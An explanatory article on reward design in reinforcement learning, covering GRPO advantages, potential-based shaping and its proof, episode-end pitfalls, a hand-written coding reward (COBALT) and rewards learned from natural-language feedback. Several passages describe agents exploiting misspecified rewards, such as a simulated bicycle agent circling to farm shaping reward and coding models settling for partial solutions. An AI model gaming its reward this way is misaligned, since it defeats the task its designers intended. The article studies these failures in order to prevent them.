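# Hand-Designed Reward Shaping and Rewards Learned from Natural-Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

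## Rewards, shaping terms and language feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In many tasks the natural choice is one point for success and nothing for failure, but success may take dozens of steps, and an untrained agent may hardly ever achieve it. Designers often help by adding rewards for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping. People can also help through language, by telling agents what to do, criticising what they did and replying to them in ordinary conversation. Researchers have found several ways to turn those words into something an agent can learn from.

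The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck a spot by feeding them first for turning slightly towards it, then only for moving closer, and finally only for touching it with the beak. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the computational method to that line of work.

### A customer-service agent

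Suppose an online shop uses a language model as a customer service agent. A customer asks it to send her order to a new address and to change the jacket in the order to one size larger. The agent can message her and call tools that read or change the shop's database. It has to identify her, open the right order, check that the parcel is still in the warehouse, check whether the larger size is in stock, ask her to confirm, and save both changes.

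τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests agents on tasks much like this one. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a second language model playing the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an attempt succeeds only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. A program checks the second condition by searching the agent's messages for the required text. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark for business workflows, in which neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see the expected database.

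The *state* consists of the conversation so far, the contents of the database, and whatever the customer wants but has not yet mentioned. The agent sees only part of it. An *action* is one complete turn by the agent, either a message or a tool call. Each turn consists of many tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so each token can also be counted as an action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts tokens as actions for models that write one long answer, and turns as actions for agents that interact with something outside themselves. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Here, the policy is the language model itself.

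After each action the agent receives a reward. The *task reward* defines the goal and measures how well the agent has done. In the shop, it is 1 after the last turn if the database is right, and 0 otherwise. A task reward like this, which comes once and depends only on the final result, is an *outcome reward*. A reward for an intermediate step, such as opening the right order, is a *process reward*.

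What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from step t onwards:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the conversation lasts 20 turns and ends in success, the return from the first turn is γ¹⁹, which is about 0.83 for γ = 0.99 and 0.14 for γ = 0.9. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that language-model training often uses γ = 1, so that success is worth the same however long it took.

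The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average return the policy collects from that state onward. With γ = 1 and a single point for success, this is the chance of success. If the agent has the right order open and goes on to succeed in 8 out of 10 attempts, the value of that state is 0.8. The *advantage* of an action is the average return after taking it minus the value of the state. If the agent edits somebody else's order by mistake and its chance of success drops to 0.1, the advantage of that edit is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7.

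### The trouble with one reward at the end

An agent can only learn from a success it has had, which creates the exploration problem. If a task needs ten correct decisions, and the agent gets each of them right half the time, about one attempt in a thousand will earn the reward. All the others score zero, including those that went wrong only at the last step. A language model that knows a lot about customer service starts with better odds, but it faces the same problem on a hard enough task.

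When the reward does arrive, it is unclear which actions earned it. Working that out is called *credit assignment*. Zhang puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one reported set-up on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and fails, a single score for the whole task penalizes the dozens of correct actions that follow as much as the mistake. If an agent wastes five turns and then succeeds, the score rewards the wasted turns too.

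Process rewards are the obvious remedy, but they require someone or something to judge each step, and it is often hard to tell whether a step was right before the task is over. Zhang examined 42 credit-assignment methods in full, and 32 of them try to solve this problem.

### Learning by comparing attempts

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods. The agent makes an attempt, and the update then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative one, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage. A great deal therefore depends on how one estimates the advantage. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard method in earlier work, trains a second large model to predict values. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which drops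 the value model. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage A_i. Here is the calculation for four attempts at the jacket order, where the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
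|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Made both changes | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Changed the address only | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Edited a stranger's order | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Ran out of turns | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Attempt 2 was half right and attempt 3 did real damage, but both get −0.58. So does every turn in attempt 3, including any sensible ones at the start. If attempt 1 had also failed, every reward would equal the mean and the agent would learn nothing from the group. Larger groups make that less likely; *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

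Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lone success change the policy more than a success that others share. When two attempts out of four succeed, each success has an advantage of +1, but when only one succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant that leaves out the division, because dividing gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. However, tasks that the agent solves only occasionally then count for less, and the agent may have the most to learn from those.

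The same arithmetic shows how an extra reward can affect learning. Suppose all four attempts fail, and the designer adds a reward of 0.3 for a correct change of address. The rewards are 0, 0.3, 0 and 0, and attempt 2 now has an advantage of 1.73. The agent can learn from these attempts again, but it learns to change the address and ignore the jacket. A smaller bonus would not help in this case. A bonus of 0.01 also gives an advantage of 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus.

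### Fresh attempts and stored ones

Plain GRPO is *on-policy*, which means it learns from attempts that the current policy has just made. An *off-policy* method can also learn from attempts by an older version of the policy, another agent or a person. It usually keeps a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that it samples from later in training. Deep Q-Networks, a family of game-playing agents, learn this way.

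Reusing old attempts reduces the need for new ones, but the learner has to correct for the fact that an older policy produced them. A common correction is the importance weight, which is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, the action counts double. The weights become extreme when the two policies differ greatly, so PPO and GRPO limit how much the weight can affect any one update.

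Language-model training is mostly on-policy, and developers typically throw attempts away after the update, as *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) points out. In practice it is not always strictly on-policy, since trainers commonly take one to four update steps on the same batch, and the data is slightly old from the second step onwards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) suggests that buffers have been less popular here because the range of possible outputs is enormous, rewards are sparse and tasks are long, which makes values hard to estimate from old data.

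Cost is a reason to use a buffer, and *Buffer Matters* (2026) describes several methods that bring it back. One of them draws on stored attempts with a non-zero reward only when everything in the current batch has scored zero. *ReFlow* (2026) builds a training system around a buffer that tracks how stale each attempt is. A buffer complicates reward design because a stored step normally carries the reward it earned at the time. If the designer later changes the reward, the agent trains on a mixture of old and new rewards.

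### Four places to put a signal

A hand-written rule, a trainer's approval and a customer's complaint can all help an agent learn, but someone has to choose where in training to use them. Bahrpeyma sorts methods into four classes by what they do to the task reward. The classes are Bahrpeyma's own, not standard terms in the field. They mainly cover signals that change during training, but the same division works for fixed signals.

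- Add the signal to the task reward. The agent trains on the sum, while the task reward alone still measures success. The added part is the *shaping term*. Novelty bonuses are an example: the agent earns extra for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the bonus shrinks as they become familiar.
- Replace the task reward. In TAMER, a method from 2009, a person watches the agent and gives a simple yes or no to its choices, and the agent learns from a model of that person's judgements. A model that predicts how good a state, action or answer is goes by the name of *reward model*, and a reward that stands in for the task reward is a *replacement reward*.
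- Redistribute or relabel the task reward. One method from 2024 takes the score for a finished text and spreads it over the tokens, keeping the total the same. Hindsight relabelling changes the goal instead. An attempt that changed only the address becomes a successful attempt at the task "change the address", and here the total need not stay the same.
- Leave the reward alone and intervene elsewhere. COACH takes a trainer's positive or negative feedback as a direct estimate of the advantage, so it goes straight into the policy update.

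TAMER and COACH start from much the same data, a person's approval or disapproval, but belong to different classes, so the source of a signal does not determine its class. For example, a supervisor might comment that the agent should have looked up the stock before promising a larger size. A designer could add a small bonus for stock checks, or use the comment to train a reward model that replaces the database check. The designer could also use the comment to shift the blame for a failed attempt onto the turn where the agent made the promise. Or the designer could leave the reward unchanged, show the agent the comment, let it try again, and train it to imitate the better attempt.

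Whether a signal is added to the task reward or replaces it affects what researchers can prove. A classical theorem guarantees that adding a shaping term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising each state is, leaves the best policies unchanged under stated conditions. Bahrpeyma stresses that this theorem applies directly only to signals that designers add to the task reward. A reward that replaces the task reward needs a separate proof, which it usually lacks.

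### Instructions, critiques and replies

Language can reach an agent before or after it acts. An *instruction* comes before, such as "Never change an order until the customer has confirmed." A *critique* comes afterwards, from someone who has set out to assess the work, such as a supervisor reading the transcript. A *reply in passing* comes from someone who is busy with something else, such as a customer who writes "No, the other order" because she wants her jacket, not because she wants to train the agent. Unlike instructions and critiques, replies in passing take nobody extra time, and they arrive in large numbers. But they are harder to interpret. For example, a customer who changes the subject may be satisfied or may have given up.

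A comment *evaluates* if it indicates how good some behaviour was, and it *directs* if it indicates what to do, regardless of when it is given. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar distinction between critique of current or past behaviour and direct influence on the agent's decisions. Many comments do both. A correction indicates what to do and, as the survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) observes, also implies that the original action was wrong. But "that was wrong" doesn't indicate which other action to take, so a designer who reduces a correction to a score of −1 keeps only the evaluation.

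In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one player teaching the other through written messages. Teachers made evaluative comments in 63% of games, described what was desirable in 34%, and gave commands in only 6%. In the shop, a description might be "customers care more about the delivery date than the price". Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to evaluation as their pupils' scores rose. Commands were probably rare partly because, in this game, it was harder to spell out the best route than to describe what made a route good.

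Passing replies need interpretation before they are useful. A user who says "No, the other order" is marking the agent's last turn as a mistake and also directing it to a different order. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a language model to interpret such replies. The model reads the agent's turn and the response that followed, then judges whether the response contains information that would have improved the turn. If so, it writes a short, concrete hint. The response may also be a tool's output, in which case the model is instructed not to fault the agent for lacking information that only the tool call could have produced.

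## The case for hand-designed shaping

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. They gave the agent a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point. On every lap it earned the reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

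Supporters of hand-designed shaping think the circling shows only that the bonus had the wrong form, and that a simple rule would have prevented it. They think a designer who knows a task should put that knowledge into the reward. The result is usually a few lines of code that anyone can read, and computing it requires no human raters or second model. A bonus with the right form also cannot change which policy is best, even when the designer is wrong about which states are promising.

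### The theorem

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the result behind that last claim in 1999. It concerns Markov decision processes, which are tasks where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The designer scores how promising each state s is with a number Φ(s), the state's potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, the shaping term is:

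F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. The potential has to stay fixed during training; potentials that change need a further argument. As Bahrpeyma restates it, the theorem has two halves:

- *Sufficiency.* If the shaping term has this form, the task has exactly the same optimal policies with it as without it.
- *Necessity.* Among shaping terms that depend only on the state, the action and the next state, no other form is safe whatever the transition probabilities and the task reward happen to be. (Rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is also safe, but adds no guidance.)

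Sufficiency has a short proof. Take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping rewards along it:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one in the third, and so on. After T steps only the two ends are left:

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

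The same sum applies from any later state. The value of taking action a in state s, Q(s, a), falls by Φ(s) for every action, so their ranking does not change. Klassen points out that this holds for any policy, not just the optimal one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. This is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potentials to conservative vector fields in physics. A hiker's net climb is the difference in height between the start and end of the walk, whatever the route. The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published a result of this kind in 1975.

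### A corridor with five states

A small example shows the difference between the bicycle bonus and a potential. An agent starts in state 0 of a corridor with states 0 to 4. It can step forward or back, and it earns 1 for reaching state 4, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal takes four steps, so the discounted return is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

With an added bonus of 0.5 for every forward step, walking to the goal earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 ≈ 2.45. But an agent that steps back and forth between states 0 and 1 forever earns the bonus on every second step, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63. It earns even more if it walks to state 3 and then goes back and forth between 3 and 2, never reaching the goal.

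We next replace the bonus with the potentials Φ = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for states 0 to 3, and 0 for the goal. The step from 0 to 1 earns 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.225. The step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which is worth −0.225 after one step of discounting, so the loop earns nothing in total.

| What the agent does from state 0 | No shaping | 0.5 per forward step | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
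| Walks to the goal | 0.73 | 2.45 | 0.73 |
| Steps between 0 and 1 forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Walks to 3, then steps between 3 and 2 forever | 0 | 3.08 | 0 |

The potentials change when the agent receives reward but leave all three totals the same as without shaping. The agent receives 0.225 for its first step in the right direction, long before it first reaches the goal. The last step subtracts the accumulated sum, so the agent gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 there instead of 1.

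This loop earns exactly zero shaping reward because it starts in a state with a potential of 0. Going from 1 to 2 and back loses the agent a little reward, and if all the potentials were negative, a loop would earn a little. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against the common claim that cycles generate no shaping reward. Still, no policy can raise its total by looping, because shaping shifts every policy's total by the same −Φ(s₀).

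The discount factor in the shaping term also matters. Suppose the designer omits it and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent still discounts at 0.9. The step from 0 to 1 now adds 0.25, and the step back subtracts only 0.225 after discounting. Repeating the loop forever therefore has a positive return again, about 0.13, though that is less than the return from reaching the goal in this corridor.

### What the necessity half rules out

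The necessity half means that, for any shaping term without potential form, there is some task in which the term changes the best policy. The term may still be harmless in the task at hand.

The corridor bonus, for example, is a fixed amount per forward step, so it never has potential form, whatever its size. With γ = 0.9, any bonus below about 0.27 still leaves walking to the goal as the best policy, because finishing is worth more than looping. With γ = 0.99, later bonuses from looping are discounted less, and the safe limit drops to about 0.02. To work out these limits, the designer must know the corridor's layout, its reward and the discount factor. The real advantage of a potential is that it leaves the best policy unchanged without the designer having to know any of these.

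The necessity result also relies on its own assumption about the transition dynamics, which is why *Reward Shaping* describes it as a partial converse. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has harmless shaping terms outside the potential form, including terms whose total depends on what the agent does. A designer who gives up the potential form therefore loses a general guarantee but does not necessarily do any damage.

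### Where the episode ends

The proof above assumed an infinite path, but real training episodes end when the agent reaches a final state or runs out of time. After an episode of N steps, the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) remains, where s_N is the last state. Since s_N depends on the agent's actions, this term can favour one policy over another.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering one earns a task reward of 100, and entering the other earns nothing. The designer has mistakenly given the worthless state a potential of 1,000 and the good one 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 900 for entering the worthless state and 109 for entering the good one. The agent prefers the worthless state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

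Counting the potential of the last state as zero fixes the problem. On the final step, the agent then loses whatever potential it had built up, as it did in the corridor. If it had been losing shaping reward because its potential was falling, the final step makes up the loss. Grześ had once suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one step, since the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over instead.

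Grześ's rule sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if the trainer cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. In the online shop, suppose the designer gives a potential of 0.5 to any state in which the agent has changed the customer's address correctly. Without the rule, the agent could change the address, ignore the jacket and keep the 0.5 when the conversation ends. The rule removes this extra reward for stopping halfway.

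### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives the clearest explanation of why a bad potential does no lasting harm. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Wiewiora compared two such learners. The first receives the shaping rewards and starts from, for example, a table of zeros. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with every estimate in state s set to Φ(s).

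Given the same experience, the two learners always make identical updates. When the agent in the corridor first steps from 0 to 1, the shaped learner receives a reward of 0.225 and values the next state at 0, so its estimate is 0.225 too low. The other learner receives no reward but values the next state at 0.25, so its estimate is also too low by 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Wiewiora proves by induction that the updates continue to match, so the two tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). Because that difference is the same for every action in a state, an agent that chooses by comparing the actions' estimates, as nearly all do, behaves identically in both cases.

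In these terms, a potential is the designer's first guess at the values, and experience can correct it. This explains the guarantee but also makes it look more modest, since a good first guess speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the initial estimates are too low, the number of steps needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

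He suggests that anyone using a table should fill in the potentials at the start and skip the shaping rewards. Agents based on neural networks have no table to fill in, so shaping remains the practical way to supply the guess. Bahrpeyma notes that the exact equivalence does not hold for these agents in general, because changing a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others.

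### Finding a potential that helps

The theorem doesn't guarantee that shaping will speed up learning. That requires a good Φ, which someone must either find or learn, for example from a vision-language model's judgements. The ideal Φ is the optimal value function V*(s), the return from s under the best policy. In the corridor, V* is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 0 to 3. If the designer uses these numbers as potentials, the agent earns exactly 0 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and less than 0 for every step back. It can then tell a good action from a bad one after a single step.

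A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so the realistic aim is a rough estimate of it. Klassen describes how Ng and his co-authors made their estimate for one task, in which the agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner and loses 1 point per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent 10 squares from the goal should need about 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 steps, so the potential there is −12.5.

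In a harder version, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The designers estimated the length of the whole trip and assumed that each of its five legs takes a fifth of the time, so an agent that has collected two flags is about halfway. A checklist for the customer service agent could work the same way, with the potential rising as the agent identifies the customer, opens the order and checks the stock.

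Even a perfect potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V*. When the initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. With an initial estimate of 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try all of them, possibly many times. With −1, a poor action tried early looks better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps choosing it. Starting from 0 worked much better, and moving the initial estimates by 0.01 removed most of the remaining instability.

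Müller and Kudenko shift the potential to correct the mismatch between the initial estimates and the ordinary reward per step. Adding the same constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every non-final state adds b to the reward for every step except the last, without changing which states the designer prefers. They derive the value of b that cancels the mismatch. On the grid with a single reward at the goal, only the agents with the matching shift found the best route within 250,000 steps.

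They also tried the shift with Deep Q-Networks on two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and loses 1 point per step. The potential was the car's speed. Of the shifts they tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the loss per step, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent earns a point for every step that it keeps a pole upright. Agents with shifts of zero or below did better than an agent without shaping, while agents with shifts above zero hardly learned. According to the theorem, none of these shifts changes the optimal policy in either task.

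Shifting can cause a problem at the end of an episode. On the grid where the agent loses 1 point per step, with γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of 0, the recommended shift lowers every non-final potential by 20. Since the last state must have potential zero, the shift raises the final step's reward by 20, wherever the episode ends. Some agents ran out of time in a random square, received this large reward and kept returning there. The other runs converged very quickly. The stuck agents would in principle have recovered eventually, but not within the training budget.

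With smooth potentials, discounting can also turn a small improvement into a penalty. If γ = 0.9, moving from a state with potential 0.5 to one with 0.55 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential gives some wrong signals like this, and they use exponentially growing potentials to reduce the problem.

The guarantee can also hinder learning. Forbes and colleagues tested several methods that make a novelty bonus harmless, either by subtracting it later in the episode or by phasing it out during training. They used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which agents rarely score without such a bonus. None of these methods did better than the plain bonus, which has no guarantee. Their own method did, by adjusting the bonus only where it would change which action is best. When rewards are very sparse, a bonus without the guarantee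 can therefore be a better choice than some bonuses with it.

### A hand-written reward for a coding model

Language-model training raises another difficulty, because plain GRPO compares each attempt's score only with its group's average. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, potential-based shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the score of every attempt. All attempts at the same task start from the same state, so they all get the same addition. Subtracting the average removes it, so the shaping has no effect.

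In the jacket order example, all four attempts failed, but a bonus of 0.3 for a correct address gave the agent something to learn from. In potential form, the 0.3 would be subtracted again at the end of the conversation, and all four attempts would score zero as before. A potential can help only if the trainer computes a separate advantage for each turn. It then works as a hand-written baseline that lowers the return from each turn onwards by the designer's estimate of how well the conversation was already going.

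Designers of language-model rewards often do without the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, train models with 8 billion parameters to write and repair programs. The model writes a program, sees one of the public tests that it failed, and tries again. COBALT first collects attempts of up to three turns from a reference model and cuts them into partial histories. During training the model continues each history with just one new program, and GRPO compares 16 such programs per history. The reward has three hand-written parts. The largest depends on the share of tests the program passes:

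| Tests passed | Correctness reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

The second part is an improvement term, 0.1 × (the new program's pass rate − the best earlier pass rate). The third part is a format term, which subtracts 0.9 for a badly formatted or repetitive answer and gives a valid one a small bonus for longer reasoning and for certain keywords in that reasoning. The total is clipped to between −1 and 1.

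In preliminary studies, Chen and colleagues tried a simpler reward, the pass rate itself, and found that the models learned to keep producing partially correct programs. This may be because the pass rate can favor a safe partial solution over a risky attempt at a complete one. Suppose a model can write either a program that is sure to pass 90% of the tests or a riskier one that has an even chance of passing all of them or none. The expected reward under the pass rate is 0.9 for the safe program and 0.5 for the risky one, while the staged reward changes these values to 0.2 and 0.45.

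The staged reward still favors a guaranteed partial solution more than a success-only reward would. If only full success earned a reward, any chance of a full solution would beat a guaranteed half-solution. Under COBALT's stages, that chance has to be above about 27%.

The improvement term looks more like potential-based shaping, because it subtracts an old score from a new one. If the potential is a tenth of the best pass rate so far and γ = 1, the potential-based reward equals COBALT's term when a new program beats the previous best. When the new program is worse, the best pass rate stays the same, so the potential-based reward is zero, whereas COBALT's term is negative. For example, if the best earlier program passed 80% of the tests and the new one passes 30%, the model loses 0.05 and does not get it back by returning to 80% on the next turn.

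Using the last pass rate instead of the best one would fix that, but not the problem at the end of the episode. In COBALT's training, the episode ends after one program, so the final potential has to be zero and a proper shaping term would be −Φ(s). That term depends only on the earlier programs, so it is the same for all 16 new ones. COBALT's term includes a part like this, −0.1 × the best earlier pass rate, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group's average reward, apart from the effect of clipping. This leaves 0.1 × the new program's pass rate, which is the continuous partial credit that Chen and colleagues rejected, at a tenth of the weight.

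The theorem therefore does not apply to COBALT's reward, whose safety depends on the sizes the designers chose for its terms. A correct, well-formatted program gets 1, while a partly correct one gets less than 0.3 before the format bonus. That gap helps when at least one of the 16 programs is correct. If all of them pass more than half the tests but none passes every test, they all get the same 0.2, and their rewards differ only in the improvement and format terms. As with the 0.01 bonus for a correct address, standard GRPO scales these small differences up to the size of large ones, so on such problems the model learns from partial credit and the length of its reasoning.

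COBALT nonetheless improved results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems. The share of problems solved rose from 22.7% to 31.7% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3. Those gains come from the whole method, including how it selects and reuses the partial histories, so they do not show how much the hand-written reward contributed.

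## The case for learning a reward model from what people say

A supervisor who reads the customer service agent's transcript may see at once that the agent promised the larger jacket too early, but have no idea how to write a formula for good service. Supporters of learned rewards therefore want designers to collect people's remarks and train a reward model on them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains an early version of the argument: language is a natural way for people to give feedback, so translating their remarks into training data would let them give it much more efficiently.

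A remark can also carry more information than a rating or a comparison. When someone picks the better of two attempts, the choice conveys at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The attempts may differ in twenty turns, and the choice does not show which turn mattered. A remark such as "You should have checked the stock before promising the larger size" identifies the mistake and the remedy, but a person or a program has to interpret it.

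In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) presented an early method for producing a shaping term from language, which they tested on Montezuma's Revenge. They collected 6,870 descriptions of three-second clips of people playing, and trained a network to predict whether a mix of actions matched an instruction. The potential was the predicted probability of a match minus that of a mismatch. For "climb down the ladder", the potential tended to fall when the agent did anything other than move down. On 15 tasks, agents with the shaping term averaged 1,529 successful episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 without it. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one, whose instructions included "jump", a word the network often misinterpreted.

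Goyal and colleagues kept the shaping reward potential-based and treated the agent's past actions as part of the state. A misread instruction could therefore slow learning but not change which policy was best. The methods below lack that protection because their learned reward replaces the task reward.

### From comments to feature weights

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, one player taught another through written messages. The pupil had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values. The researchers assumed that an object's reward is the sum of the weights of its features, such as its colour. Their method estimates these weights in three steps.

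1. Work out which features the comment is about. Praise or criticism refers to the objects the pupil has just collected, a correction to the objects it should have collected, and a description to the features it names. The method rescales the feature counts so that they add up to 1.
2. Measure the sentiment. A standard word-based tool gives each comment a score between −1 and 1, which the researchers multiplied by 30.
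3. Find the weights that best explain the sentiment, using linear regression.

With only two features, pink and yellow, the regression assumes that:

sentiment = (pink share × pink weight) + (yellow share × yellow weight) + noise

It is a Bayesian regression, so it starts with a guess and revises it after each comment. Here both weights start at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5, as in the study. The comments and sentiment scores below also come from the study, but the object counts are made up.

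| Comment | What it refers to | Pink share | Yellow share | Sentiment | New pink weight | New yellow weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think Yellow is bad" | The colour yellow | 0 | 1 | −16 | 0 | −15.7 |
| "Not a good move" | The 1 pink and 3 yellow objects just collected | 0.25 | 0.75 | −10 | 4.7 | −15.4 |
| "Top left would have been better" | The 4 pink and 1 yellow objects in that corner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17 | 23.8 | −17.5 |

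The second comment is a criticism, yet it raises the weight for pink. With yellow at −15.7 and pink at 0, the regression predicts a sentiment of 0.75 × (−15.7) ≈ −11.8. The actual score is higher, at −10, so the regression attributes part of the difference to the pink object. The final weights are larger than any value in the game because the factor of 30 is arbitrary. Their scale doesn't matter here, since doubling every weight would not change which objects the pupil should collect.

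The researchers tested three artificial pupils with 148 new participants. The "literal" pupil followed the steps above. The "pragmatic" pupil also treated a neutral mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and lowered the weights of features that the teacher had not mentioned. The third was a small neural network that learned from the earlier games to predict the weights directly. Over ten rounds, the literal pupil earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic pupil 42.8%. Human pupils had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their own scores.

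A few assumptions about conversation therefore closed most of the gap to human pupils. But the literal and pragmatic pupils recognised colours and corners using word lists that the researchers had written for this game, so a new task would need new lists.

### From comments to labelled states

A single sentiment score also cannot represent a comment like "the start is good, but the end is bad". *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a language model to split such comments into labels for individual states.

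In their main experiment, an agent crosses a 5-by-10 grid in ten moves, going only up or right. It should follow a particular path that the human evaluator can see but the agent cannot. Household objects on the grid serve as landmarks. One participant approved the first two steps and added, "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." GPT-4o received the comment, the agent's route and the positions of the landmarks. It decided whether the comment evaluated the route or corrected it, then listed squares, labeling each 1 for good or 0 for bad.

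The reward model estimates how likely each square is to be on the path:

estimate = (0.5 + number of positive labels) / (1 + number of labels)

A square without labels has a score of 0.5. One positive label raises it to 0.75, and one negative label lowers it to 0.25. The agent then takes the route with the highest total score and receives the next comment.

The researchers recruited 26 people, mostly university students, who gave 772 pieces of feedback. Each run had four rounds. All of them wrote comments, some with instructions on how to phrase them and some without. In separate runs, the same people either chose the better of two routes or gave a verdict on a whole route, such as "amazing", which a sentiment tool turned into a single score. The researchers also simulated agents that received the true reward.

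| Feedback | Runs that ended with exactly the right path |
|---|---|
| Comments, with instructions | 25.5% |
| Comments, without instructions | 0% |
| Choice between two routes | 0% |
| Overall verdict | 0% |
| True reward for each square visited | 25.0% |
| True total for the whole route | 0% |

Finding the exact path is a strict test, but counting wrong steps gives similar results. Four comments with instructions cut the errors to about a third, leaving significantly fewer than comparisons did. After the first round, these comments also worked better than the true reward for each square. The true reward covers only squares the agent has visited, whereas a person can point to a better square elsewhere.

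Without instructions, comments were no better than comparisons. The instructions asked people to describe particular squares or steps, and not to mention earlier attempts, the hidden path or movements such as "turn right later". The advantage therefore depended on people adapting their language to the translator.

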